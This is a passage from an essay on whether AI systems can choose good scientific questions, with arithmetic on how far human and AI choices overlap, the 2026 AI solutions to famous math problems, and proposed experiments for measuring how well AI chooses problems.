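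Scientists' incentives have proved hard to change, and funders' reforms have had mixed results. One obstacle is that funders can't see how hard scientists work, and AI could avoid it. A funder can record every calculation an AI agent makes, and the agent has no career to lose, so the funder could pay for a long series of risky attempts without worrying that the agent was idle. This is a good reason to let AI carry out more risky projects, but people could still choose them. The scientists and companies running the agents would still have reputations to protect.

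### When people and AI miss the same questions

Debates about whether people or AI would choose better often overlook how far their choices overlap. Suppose a field has 100 good questions, of which scientists would cover 30 and an AI system would also cover 30. The number they cover together is

30 + 30 − overlap

If the AI system chose its 30 questions independently of the scientists, about 9 would match the scientists' 30, and together they would cover 51. If 27 matched, they would cover only 33. The AI system is equally good at choosing in both cases, but it adds 21 questions to the field's coverage in the first case and only 3 in the second.

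The system that chooses best by itself may therefore be a poor addition:

| AI system | Good questions it covers alone | Shared with scientists | Covered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chooser, unrelated habits | 30 | 9 | 51 |
| Average chooser, nearly the same habits | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| Better chooser, similar habits | 40 | 28 | 42 |
| Worse chooser, very different habits | 20 | 2 | 48 |

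The AI system that covers 40 questions alone would be the better choice for replacing scientists, but the one that covers only 20, mostly different from the scientists' own, would be better for adding to their work. That benefit depends on having money for the extra work. If a funder could afford only 30 projects in total, adding AI could change which questions were covered but not raise the number above 30.

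Nobody has measured this overlap for good questions. Some overlap seems likely, because language models learned from a literature that reflects scientists' choices. Using models from several companies may not reduce it much, since the models tend to share preferences. The agents' ideas in *IdeaTaste* overlapped little with those of human researchers, but new ideas help only if they are good, and reviewers rated most of these poorly.

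People can also increase the overlap by following only the AI suggestions that resemble their own ideas, which the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey tended to prefer. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* reports simulations suggesting that human uniqueness is especially valuable in saturated fields. This makes sense because repeating an idea adds little when many people already have it.

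A laboratory could measure the overlap on a small scale. It could take 200 genes that a genome-wide experiment had flagged, ask biologists and an AI system to choose 60 each, and then test all 200. Testing only the chosen genes would be cheaper and would show which choices were good, but it would not show which good genes both had missed.

### What solving famous problems shows about choosing

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. This was an extraordinary achievement, but people had already identified the problems as important. Mathematicians have long published lists of such problems. David Hilbert drew up 23 in 1900, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven. Solving a problem from a list like these does not show that an AI system would have thought to pose it.

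Solving a hard problem involves some choices about what to work on. A mathematician, or an AI system working alone, has to decide which smaller result to prove first and when to give up on an approach. The final goal makes these choices easier to judge, because a smaller result is useful if it helps with the proof.

It can also be hard to tell where an approach came from. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) recounts a dispute that followed OpenAI's announcement that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether extensive work he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have contributed. OpenAI said it had investigated and ruled this out for their recent work. If companies did train models on scientists' private conversations, the models might pick up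 unpublished questions, and human and AI choices would then overlap more.

AI may already be good at choosing mathematical questions without anyone noticing. People see at once that a proof of a famous conjecture matters, but an important new question may look minor for decades. George Boole published his algebra of logic in the mid-nineteenth century, and engineers began using it to design electrical circuits only in the 1930s. If an AI system proposed something comparable today, reviewers might give it a low score.

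As AI gets better at answering questions, choosing them may become a larger part of scientists' work. The economist Ajay Agrawal, whom Zhang quotes, thinks posing the question is now the most valuable part of research. Which questions to choose depends partly on what people care about. An AI system might correctly predict that research on baldness would produce more discoveries than research on a rare childhood disease, but that wouldn't settle which one a public funder should support.

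Mathematics would be a good field for testing how well AI chooses problems, because AI can now also help solve them. Several AI systems and several groups of mathematicians could each list 20 new problems. The organizers would keep the authorship secret, since a famous name can make a problem popular, and spend the same amount of computing time on every problem. Ten years later, they could compare how often other mathematicians had used the results for something the lists didn't mention.
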